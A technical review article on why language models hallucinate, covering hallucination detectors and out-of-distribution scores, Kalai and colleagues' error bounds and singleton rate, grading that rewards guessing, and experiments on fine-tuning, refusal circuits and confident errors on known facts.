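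The researchers combined semantic entropy, a variant of it, and two other measures of agreement among 20 sampled answers. They tested four models on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. The combination had the highest AUROC in six of the eight pairings of model and dataset, from 0.829 to 0.914 on CoQA and from 0.936 to 0.966 on TriviaQA. When the threshold allowed 10% false alarms, it caught 57 to 71% of the bad prompts on CoQA and 82 to 91% on TriviaQA. Single detectors sometimes did slightly better, but each did poorly in some pairings. For example, word overlap among the answers caught 73% with a DeepSeek model on CoQA but only 45% with the same model on TriviaQA.

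The labels probably favored detectors that measure agreement between answers. A prompt counted as correct only if at least 18 of its 20 answers overlapped enough in wording with the reference answer, and answers that all resemble one reference tend to resemble each other. All four detectors measure agreement, so combining them still misses errors that every sample repeats.

The guarantee on false alarms requires a large calibration set. Li and colleagues say their usual 1,000 prompts are too few for a strong guarantee, so in the experiments they adjusted the threshold by hand to reach a 10% false alarm rate. The guarantee also assumes that new prompts the model answers correctly resemble those in the calibration set. If users start asking a different kind of question, the p-values are no longer valid. Unusual inputs can therefore make a hallucination detector unreliable even if they don't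 cause the hallucinations.

Both tasks use the same arithmetic but different calibration sets. In the original OOD version, the set contains examples from the training distribution, so a small p-value means that an input is unlike the training data. Li and colleagues instead used prompts the model answers correctly, so a small p-value means that a prompt is unlike the ones the model gets right. The same arithmetic would work equally well for detecting spam or faulty engines.

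### An experiment that would separate them

To test whether OOD scores catch hallucinations because the inputs are unusual, researchers need a set of questions labeled both for whether the input is unusual and for whether the model's answer is hallucinated. They could create one by training a model on biographies of invented people, with some facts left out, and then asking about those people in two styles. One style would match the training text, and the other, such as legal language, would never appear in it. The table shows the results to expect from a score that measures only how unusual the input is and from one that measures only label uncertainty.

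| Question | Answer | Measure of unusual inputs | Measure of label uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual style, fact in the training text | Right | Passes | Passes |
| Usual style, fact missing | Wrong | Passes | Flags, unless the model is confident in its guess |
| New style, fact in the training text | Right | Flags | Passes |
| New style, fact missing | Wrong | Flags | Flags, unless the model is confident in its guess |

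The two middle rows distinguish the scores. The experiment would also directly measure whether the new style causes errors. If the model answers a question correctly in the usual style but incorrectly in the new one, the new style must have caused the error, because the facts are the same in both cases.

An easier test would be to compute NCI and fDBD on Ren and colleagues' summaries, which already have a source and a human rating. If the two scores fail to separate CNN articles from BBC ones, as perplexity and energy did, but still pick out the badly rated summaries among the BBC articles, they detect errors rather than unusual inputs. The opposite result would be the first good evidence that they detect unusual inputs, as their origin in OOD detection suggests.

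## Proofs that language models err on familiar kinds of question

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model can make errors even when its training text contains no falsehoods and users' prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in training. No input is out-of-distribution (OOD) in this setting, so the errors need another explanation.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors under these conditions, and neither does one that recites random training documents. But pretraining fits a model to the whole training distribution, and neither of these models fits it well. The theorem holds for any model, but it mainly constrains those whose probabilities match the training text more closely.

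### From judging answers to writing them

The proof links two tasks. If a model can't tell valid answers from errors, it can't write only valid ones either. Kalai and colleagues call the judging task Is-It-Valid. A tester mixes valid answers from the training distribution with an equal number of random errors, and a classifier has to sort them. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts an answer if the model gives that answer a probability above $1/E$, where $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If $V$ is the largest number of valid answers to any question, then

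$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{IIV}} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own answers that are wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{IIV}}$ is the share of the mixed answers that the classifier sorts wrongly, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from the two mistakes a classifier can make. A wrong answer that the classifier accepts has a weight of at most $1/(2E)$ among the mixed answers to its question, but the model writes it with probability above $1/E$. Accepted errors are therefore at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test.

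The classifier can also reject valid answers. Suppose the answers it rejects make up 20% of the training text, and so 10% of the mixed test. About 20% of a calibrated model's own output will also be answers below the threshold. Almost all of that 20% must be errors, because each question has only a few valid answers, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/E$.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and the text always answers birthday questions, the model has no information about the date and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the mixture. The right date and "I don't know" both count as valid, so $V$ is 2. The formula gives an error rate of at least $1 - 2/364$, or 99.5%, and the true rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

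### Calibrated guesses and abstentions

The term $\delta$ compares the share of the model's writing that lies above the threshold with the share of the training text that does. Anyone with samples of both can estimate it. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the slope of the usual training loss as the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down. If the slope isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so a flexible enough model should end pretraining with a small $\delta$.

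This differs from the everyday sense of calibration. Suppose 20% of questions concern people missing from the training text, and a model answers "I don't know" to exactly those and gives the correct date for the rest. It makes no errors, but $\delta$ is 0.2 because the training text always gives a date, and this cancels the bound. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues conclude that models trained to be reliable should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

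Several writers have argued that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". In a summary for OpenAI, they again write that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Their reply is sound, but a program that abstains on nearly everything is little use as a chatbot.

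The proof also doesn't predict wrong answers to which the model assigns a high probability. A calibrated model guessing a birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, even if it states its answer without hedging. Asked again, it would probably give another date, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday, and a detector that compares repeated answers would detect the inconsistency. An error that appears in every sample needs a different explanation, such as a myth in the training text or an overconfident model.

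### The singleton rate

The formula gives a number only if the classifier's error rate is known. Kalai and colleagues calculate this rate for arbitrary facts, which have no pattern a model could learn. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions.

They estimate the share of questions the model has never met with a method due to Alan Turing. Suppose a training set contains ten mentions of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's and one each of two obscure people's. The singleton rate, $sr$, is the number of questions answered exactly once divided by the number of training examples, here 2/10. Turing's estimate is that the next question has about a 20% chance of concerning someone new. (The denominator counts mentions. Half of the four people appear once, but the singleton rate is still 20%.)

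For someone new, the training data carry no information about the right date. A mathematician can therefore imagine drawing that date only after training has finished, and no algorithm could have anticipated it. Combining this with the reduction gives a bound that holds with at least 99% probability over the facts and the $N$ training examples:

$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

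With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong answers per question, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the bound is

$$0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 - 0 \approx 0.18$$

so the model gets at least 18% of its answers wrong. The third term allows for an unlucky sample, and it dominates when there are few examples:

| Training examples | Allowance for sampling | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
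| 10,000 | 0.903 | None (the formula gives −0.71) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

The bound is uninformative at 10,000 examples because the proof is cautious, not because small training sets make models more accurate. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated algorithm can nearly match the bound. The algorithm memorises every answer in the training data. On other questions, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise guesses evenly among the possible answers. With 100 million examples, it gets at most 20.1% wrong, so in this setting the singleton rate almost determines the error rate of a calibrated model that memorises well.

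Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), where they called facts seen once "monofacts". That version allowed for several kinds of fact, each with its own rate, but it had no prompts and no option to abstain. It also needed wrong statements to outnumber true ones by a huge factor. If the factor is 364 and the bound may fail 1% of the time, the older bound subtracts $3/(364 \times 0.01)$, or 0.82, which is more than the whole of a 20% rate. The corresponding term in the 2025 bound is only 0.0055.

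### Unfamiliar without being out-of-distribution

In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues define the missing mass as the probability that a new draw from the same distribution was not in the training sample. A question about an unseen person is therefore in-distribution (ID) by definition, although the input is unfamiliar. A fact seen once is even more clearly ID, because it is one of the training examples.

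The memorising algorithm correctly answers the singletons, the questions that appear once in its training data, and errs only on questions that never appear there. The theorem uses the number of singletons to estimate how many of these unseen questions there are. A real network may also forget or garble a fact that appeared once, which would add errors that this bound doesn't count.

An OOD detector would do poorly here even if it ranked the questions perfectly. Suppose 20% of questions concern unseen people, and the detector ranks exactly those as the most unusual. The usual threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and all the questions are ID, so the detector flags only 5% of them. That is a quarter of the questions about unseen people, and a separation test would count every flag as a false alarm.

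A detector of unfamiliar inputs could do much better in the arbitrary-facts setting, where a rule that flags every name missing from the training text would catch all of the memorising algorithm's errors. But the rule would need access to that text, and it would fail where facts follow a pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model must learn from observations, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. A model that has learned to add can answer a sum that never appeared in training, so flagging that sum would discard a right answer.

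### Distribution shift as one cause among several

Kalai and colleagues list other causes of error besides missing facts, including poor models. A program that predicts each word from the previous two can't determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun that settles it came before those two words. If both cases are equally common, the program gets at least half of them wrong. When asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in each of ten attempts, probably because it receives tokens instead of letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

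Some questions are also computationally hard, such as a request to decrypt a message without the key. Real training text contains falsehoods, which a model may repeat.

Kalai and colleagues also list distribution shift. Their example is the riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead, which some models may answer incorrectly. They don't measure how often that happens or prove a bound for it. They add that shift might contribute to the letter-counting errors, but think that a poor model is the larger factor, since reasoning models count correctly.

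They also expect even higher error rates when users' prompts differ in distribution from the training prompts. This is plausible for strange prompts, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, and some shifts lower the error rate. If users ask mostly about celebrities, whose birthdays appear often in the training text, the prompts have shifted but the model makes fewer errors. Similarly, in Ren and colleagues' translation experiment, the legal texts were nominally OOD, but the model translated them best of all.

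### How far the argument reaches

A singleton rate near zero doesn't guarantee accuracy. Almost every country's capital appears many times in training text, and models rarely get one wrong. But in the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that references to books and articles have been a prominent source of hallucinations, even though publications tend to be mentioned repeatedly, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other papers. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. These errors are compatible with the bound, which only sets a minimum error rate, but they mean that missing facts can't account for every invented reference.

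The forerunner also assumes, as *Innovation* (2026) makes explicit, that a model has no reliable way to tell facts from falsehoods outside the observed text. The arbitrary-facts theorem keeps this assumption, which fits birthdays but not subjects in which a model can reason its way to an answer.

### A test with controlled repetition

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. Their simplest models were bigrams, which choose each item based on the one before it. They trained the bigrams on 10,000 film records, each giving an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then had the models generate new records. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%.

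The direction of the result fits the theorem, but a perfectly calibrated model should have had an error rate of nearly 100%. Miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, and under the earlier paper's bound, a 50% error rate is possible only if miscalibration is around 0.5 or more. A bigram is also a poor model, since it can combine one film's director with another film's year even if it saw both records many times. Miao and Kearns present the relationship as qualitative because they found that its strength varied considerably with the type of model and data.

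They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two T5 and two GPT-2 models, on invented biographies. Each training set had 10,000 examples and a singleton rate between 15.5% and 99.8%. Lower rates led to fewer false biographies and better recall when the models were prompted for a particular fact. With so few examples, the 2025 bound gives no guarantee for singleton rates below about 90%, so these runs test the trend rather than the bound. The runs are still useful evidence on OOD inputs, because the error rate changed while the kind of text stayed the same.

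Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose, by repeating a small part of the training data. In the smaller T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40%, with little change in recall. Late repetition increased hallucinations in both GPT-2 models, while early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10%. GPT-2's design is closer to that of today's chatbots, so the 40% figure may not carry over to them. The hallucination measure also covers free writing, where a model can make fewer errors by returning to the facts it knows best, and Miao and Kearns warn that a model may come to favour the repeated facts.

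The published version lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech. These initials and affiliations match Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem the paper tests, so a replication by a group unconnected to them would be valuable.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Pretraining explains why a model first produces falsehoods, but developers train it further, partly to stop them. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of falsehoods to how models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Developers who select models by such scores therefore favour those that guess.

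Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing.

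Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question itself. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a model with probability $q$ of being right expects

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only when $q$ exceeds $t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The *Nature* version tests how grading affects the case for a simple safeguard. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table gives the results when no penalty for errors is stated. Its shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracies and from scores that subtract a point per error.

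| Model | Right, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated how the grader would treat errors and abstentions, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested. With no penalty, it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

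This supports the claim about incentives, but it doesn't show that accuracy grading caused the models to guess. Showing that would require training similar models under different grading rules. Even with a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. That result could come from years of training for accuracy or from the models' inability to identify which of their answers are wrong.

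## Measured causes of confident errors in language models

Proofs can show that a language model must make some errors, but explaining why a particular answer is wrong takes experiments. Alansari and Luqman repeat the common explanation that models are usually dependable on inputs from the training distribution and may hallucinate on out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. If OOD inputs were the main cause, a detector that looks only at the question could catch most hallucinations. Researchers have tested this and other explanations by counting facts in training text, changing what models train on, tracing activations, and looking for errors on questions a model can normally answer.

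### Counting facts in the training text

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues took thousands of trivia questions and counted the training documents that mention both the subject of each question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten such documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

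The counts are rough. Of the 300 matching documents the researchers read, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information.

To test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model on a collection of web pages, then trained it again without the documents relevant to a sample of trivia questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions with few, because the first model had already done badly on them. This is good evidence that missing text causes wrong answers, since the questions stayed the same. They were still ordinary trivia in form, even though their content was unfamiliar to the second model.

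*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used the monthly Wikipedia page views of a question's subject as a substitute for document counts. On the 4,000 of its 14,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model was right 15% of the time, a 20-billion-parameter model 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 19%. Size helped mainly with popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Newer models have done much better than these forecasts.

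### Facts that a model has stored but can't produce

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't recall.

To test whether a fact was stored, the researchers gave the model the passage that leads up to the fact on its Wikipedia page, usually about 100 words, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. A fact counted as stored, or "encoded", if most of the model's eight answers were right on at least one of these two tasks. To count as known, a fact had to pass four ordinary questions asked without the passage, two of them reversed. For example, one question asks where the band Oasis played its first gig, and its reverse asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

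GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. When they answered immediately, they failed to recall 26 to 34% of them. When they could write out reasoning first, the failures fell to 11 or 12%. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro, with recall measured only on encoded facts:

| Wikipedia pages | Encoded | Recalled immediately | Recalled after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most viewed fifth | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
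| Least viewed fifth | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |

The model had encoded nearly all the rare facts but recalled them much less reliably than popular ones. Reasoning helped mostly with facts that were already encoded. In models designed to reason, it recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall immediately, but only 5 to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded.

The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as having encoded a fact, but all four to count as knowing it. If a model passed each test on 90% of facts and the results were independent, it would appear to have encoded 99% of the facts and to know only 66%. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the true distortion is smaller. The distortion also can't create a difference between rare and popular facts if both are equally easy for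 the model.

Across 104 statistical tests, Calderon and colleagues also found no significant effect from switching between phrasing close to Wikipedia's and more natural phrasing. This counts against the idea that unusual style is a major cause of factual errors, although both styles were fairly ordinary. Reversing the question did matter, as GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions but 74% on reversed ones. Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, so the model could recognise answers that it failed to produce. The researchers conclude that recall gets harder when a question departs from the pattern in which the model learned the fact. This is a kind of mismatch with the training data, though a question about who played at a club is hardly an out-of-distribution input.

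The study graded answers without measuring confidence, so some of these failures may be hesitant guesses. The facts it tested are also prominent enough to appear on Wikipedia. For rarer facts, such as an obscure researcher's birthday, the model may never have been trained on text that states them, and Kalai and colleagues' bound still applies.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot partly by fine-tuning it on example questions and answers. Some of those answers may contain facts the model didn't learn in pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether such examples teach the model to make things up.

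The study used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions about places, founders, authors and similar facts. Before fine-tuning, it collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples with each of ten sets of worked examples, for a total of 170 answers per question. A fact was "highly known" if the most likely answer was right with all ten sets, and "unknown" if none of the 170 answers was right. By this test, 24% of the facts were highly known, 36% were unknown, and the rest fell into two categories in between.

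The researchers then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different contents. It learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The researchers compared its accuracy at the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, with its accuracy after 50 passes, when it had memorised every example.

| Fine-tuned on | All test questions, best stop | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, best stop | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
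|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known facts | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Unknown facts | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After memorising unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known test questions wrong. It had answered these questions reliably before, and none of them was in the fine-tuning set. Training on unfamiliar examples therefore caused errors on familiar questions, and a detector could not have predicted these errors from the questions alone.

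Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a linear formula. If $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the fine-tuning set, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

in percent. With a set that is half known and half unknown, the predicted accuracy is 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned everything.

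The harm also spread to types of question that were not in the fine-tuning data. Learning unknown answers to "Where is X located?" could lead to errors on "Who founded Y?" Gekhman and colleagues call this second test out-of-distribution, but it is so only relative to the fine-tuning examples. The coefficient for unknown facts was smaller there, at −3.0, so the harm was greater on the types of question that were in the fine-tuning data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism from related work, in which a model gives newly learned answers a higher probability even in irrelevant contexts.

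Replacing the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know" prevented most of the harm. At the best stopping point, a model fine-tuned on half known and half unknown facts answered every test question and got 43% right. When trained with the new labels, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22, and right answers fell from 43 to about 36.

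The experiment used one model and short answers, and its 50 training passes went far beyond the best stopping point. Developers can also avoid the problem by choosing training examples that match what the model has already learned. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 did this.

### The blind guess

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied what a model says when it lacks the relevant fact. They drew their test questions from the same distribution as the fine-tuning examples, so a question could be unfamiliar only because of gaps in pretraining. They say questions unfamiliar in this way tend to produce plausible falsehoods, whereas prompts unlike the fine-tuning data tend to produce nonsense.

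Their hypothesis is that fine-tuning teaches the model a single best guess for everything unfamiliar. If $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$, such as the right answer or a reward, and $\mathcal L$ is the training loss, the guess is

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal L(P, s_i)$$

The guess doesn't depend on the question. It resembles the constant prediction that image classifiers drift towards on unusual inputs, but it comes only from the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.

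The group tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one version of the fine-tuning data, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were all B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

In a trivia experiment, the researchers labelled unfamiliar training examples "I don't know", and the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead put the same number of "I don't know" labels on random examples, the model's answers no longer varied with familiarity.

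Rewards worked the same way. The model gained 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four letters earned $0.25\times2 + 0.75\times(-3) = -1.75$ points on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, and abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

Kang and colleagues measured a question's unfamiliarity by how badly the pretrained model did on it, so accuracy was bound to fall as unfamiliarity rose. More informatively, the kind of answer changed with the labels. In the multiple-choice tests, the default answer was also an unconfident guess, with probability spread over two or four letters, so a measure of label uncertainty could flag it.

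Reward models, which developers use to grade answers when training other models, behaved differently. When every unfamiliar example in the fine-tuning data was a correct answer, the reward model's grades for unfamiliar answers drifted towards "correct", even when the answers were wrong. The choice of training examples had therefore caused confident errors.

### How a half-familiar name switches off refusal

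A model that learns to say "I don't know" to new, unfamiliar questions must have some internal signal that separates them from familiar ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a model's activations as combinations of a few directions drawn from a large set. Some of these directions indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about.

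The researchers found the directions in a base model, before chat training, but intervening on them changed whether the chat version refused to answer. Chat training therefore seems to reuse a signal from pretraining. The directions also disrupted attention in the later parts of the network that normally move facts about an entity to the final token.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The paper describes circuits that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar entities, and so determine whether the model answers a factual question or professes ignorance. According to a review of the paper, the model refuses by default, as if every name were unfamiliar, but a well-known name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that suppress the refusal.

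The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. The review's example is Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher. His name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model lacks the answer, in which case it invents one. The model would have refused to answer about an obscure person, and would probably have answered correctly about a more famous one.

In effect, the known-entity features act as an internal familiarity detector for the model's input. They respond to a person's name, but a correct answer depends on a particular fact about that person. An external detector that scored questions by how familiar the names are would also fail to flag the Karpathy question, because his name is familiar.

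Tracing a circuit shows that a mechanism exists, but not how many errors it causes. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes its work as deep studies of simple tasks. Also, a model whose refusal is suppressed may not assign a high probability to any one invented answer.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for confident errors on facts that a model has demonstrably learned. A larger study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues), followed in October 2025. Both studies tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

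In the October study, the researchers first collected six answers to each question, the most likely one and five random samples, using a prompt with three worked examples. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right, which was the case for about 66% of the questions in TriviaQA and 31% in Natural Questions. The models never gave the right answer to about 30% of the questions in TriviaQA and 62% in Natural Questions. The few remaining questions had mixed results.

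The researchers then asked the known questions again with a different introduction and one worked example. Some introductions asked for accurate answers, and others imitated ordinary requests for help. The strangest, called Alice-Bob, contained deliberate spelling mistakes and a story about two students who only need a passing grade on a test. Llama normally answered that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear. When told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox".

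The table shows how often the models got known questions wrong:

| Model | TriviaQA, realistic prompts | TriviaQA, Alice-Bob | Natural Questions, realistic prompts | Natural Questions, Alice-Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 3.7% | 4.2% | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| Llama | 5.2% | 6.2% | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| Mistral | 4.9% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 12.3% |

The strange prompt added at most 3.3 percentage points to the error rate, so unusual wording accounts for only a small part of these errors. Some of the rest may come from using one worked example instead of three.

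To check that the models really had the facts, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which changes activations while the model is answering. They averaged the activations for right answers, $F$, and for wrong answers, $H$, and pushed each new activation $E$ in the direction from wrong to right:

$$E' = E + \alpha(F - H)$$

If $F$ is (2, 1), $H$ is (1, 3) and the strength $\alpha$ is 0.5, an activation of (1.2, 2.8) becomes (1.7, 1.8). The researchers applied this change to the 48 attention heads whose activations best separated right from wrong answers.

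Steering adds no facts, so it should help mainly when the model has already stored the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13 to 21% of errors on known questions and 5 to 7% of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. This supports the classification, though most errors on known questions remained. The difference doesn't prove that this particular intervention retrieved the fact, because a model that usually gives the right answer might return to it after almost any disturbance.

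The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second choice, and semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from errors. Across all models, datasets and measures, 9 to 43% of the errors on known questions were on the certain side. These are the shares for Mistral and for its instruction-tuned version, which developers have trained to follow requests:

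| Measure | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Natural Questions | Mistral-Instruct, TriviaQA | Mistral-Instruct, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Lead over second choice | 18.1% | 42.1% | 21.8% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |

In one of the February tests, the threshold for counting Mistral as "certain" was a probability of only 0.5, but about 20% of Mistral-Instruct's errors on known questions had a probability of 0.9 or more. The February study also found that Gemma-2-27B's errors were about as certain as those of the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

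The range of 9 to 43% is not a share of all hallucinations. Out of 100 TriviaQA questions, Mistral knew the answers to about 65. It got about three of these wrong with realistic prompts, and about 0.6 of the 100 were both wrong and certain by the probability measure. It never answered another 32 correctly. Errors despite knowledge were therefore a small minority of this model's errors. They may be a much larger share for newer models, since Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to failed recall, although they define knowledge differently.

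The high-certainty errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. On Natural Questions, the sets of these errors under two different realistic prompts overlapped by 13 to 41% (shared errors divided by all errors in either set), compared with 4 to 14% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. Different models, however, tended to fail on different questions. When two models both knew the answers, their errors overlapped by only 9 to 16%. A detector that uses only the question can't predict an error that one model makes and another avoids, unless it is fitted to the particular model.

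Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that they provoked these errors with chosen prompts, so the rates may differ in ordinary use. They also found that abstaining on uncertain answers worked well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones, where probes lost less accuracy.

### Falsehoods that repetition strengthens

Some errors become more likely as a model is trained on more text about a subject. Web text contains mistakes and deliberate misinformation, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that next-token training rewards a likely continuation whether or not it is true.

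Suppose 1,000 training sentences name Australia's capital, 900 as Sydney and 100 as Canberra. A model that matches this text gives Sydney a probability of 0.9. Ten times as much text in the same proportions would only make the estimate more precise. If the model answers ten times, all ten answers have a 35% chance of being Sydney, an error that semantic entropy would miss. Repeated exposure to a falsehood produces a stable error, unlike a missing fact, which tends to produce guesses that vary, as with Adam Kalai's birthday.

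True sentences can mislead a model too. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) models the competition between a frequent association and the one that the prompt supports. If $k$ is an entity and $t$ is what the text says about it, the model's starting preference is

$$\pi(k,t) = \pi(k)\,\pi(t\mid k)$$

where the first factor is how often the entity appears and the second is how often it appears in that role. Suppose Sydney accounts for 90% of mentions of the two cities, and 10% of those describe it as a capital, correctly, since it is the capital of New South Wales. Canberra accounts for the other 10%, and 60% of those describe it as a capital. The products are 0.09 for Sydney and 0.06 for Canberra, so Sydney starts ahead although every sentence is true. The rest of the prompt may still correct this, and the error occurs when that evidence is too weak.

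One of Simhi and colleagues' examples may fit this account. Mistral normally placed the Java Trench correctly in the Indian Ocean, but it answered "Pacific Ocean" when the prompt had a different introduction. Text about ocean trenches probably mentions the Pacific more often, though only a count could confirm that this caused the error.

Training after pretraining, called post-training, may strengthen a model's own falsehoods. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) scored models' false answers at successive stages of post-training and reports that the scores generally rose after a model had generated those answers. For one model, the average over 1,955 questions rose from 65.2 at the start to 74.7 at the sixth checkpoint. But for 185 questions whose false answers the model didn't generate until after the seventh checkpoint, the score had already risen from 65.4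 to 78.9 by the third, so something else in post-training must have contributed to that increase.

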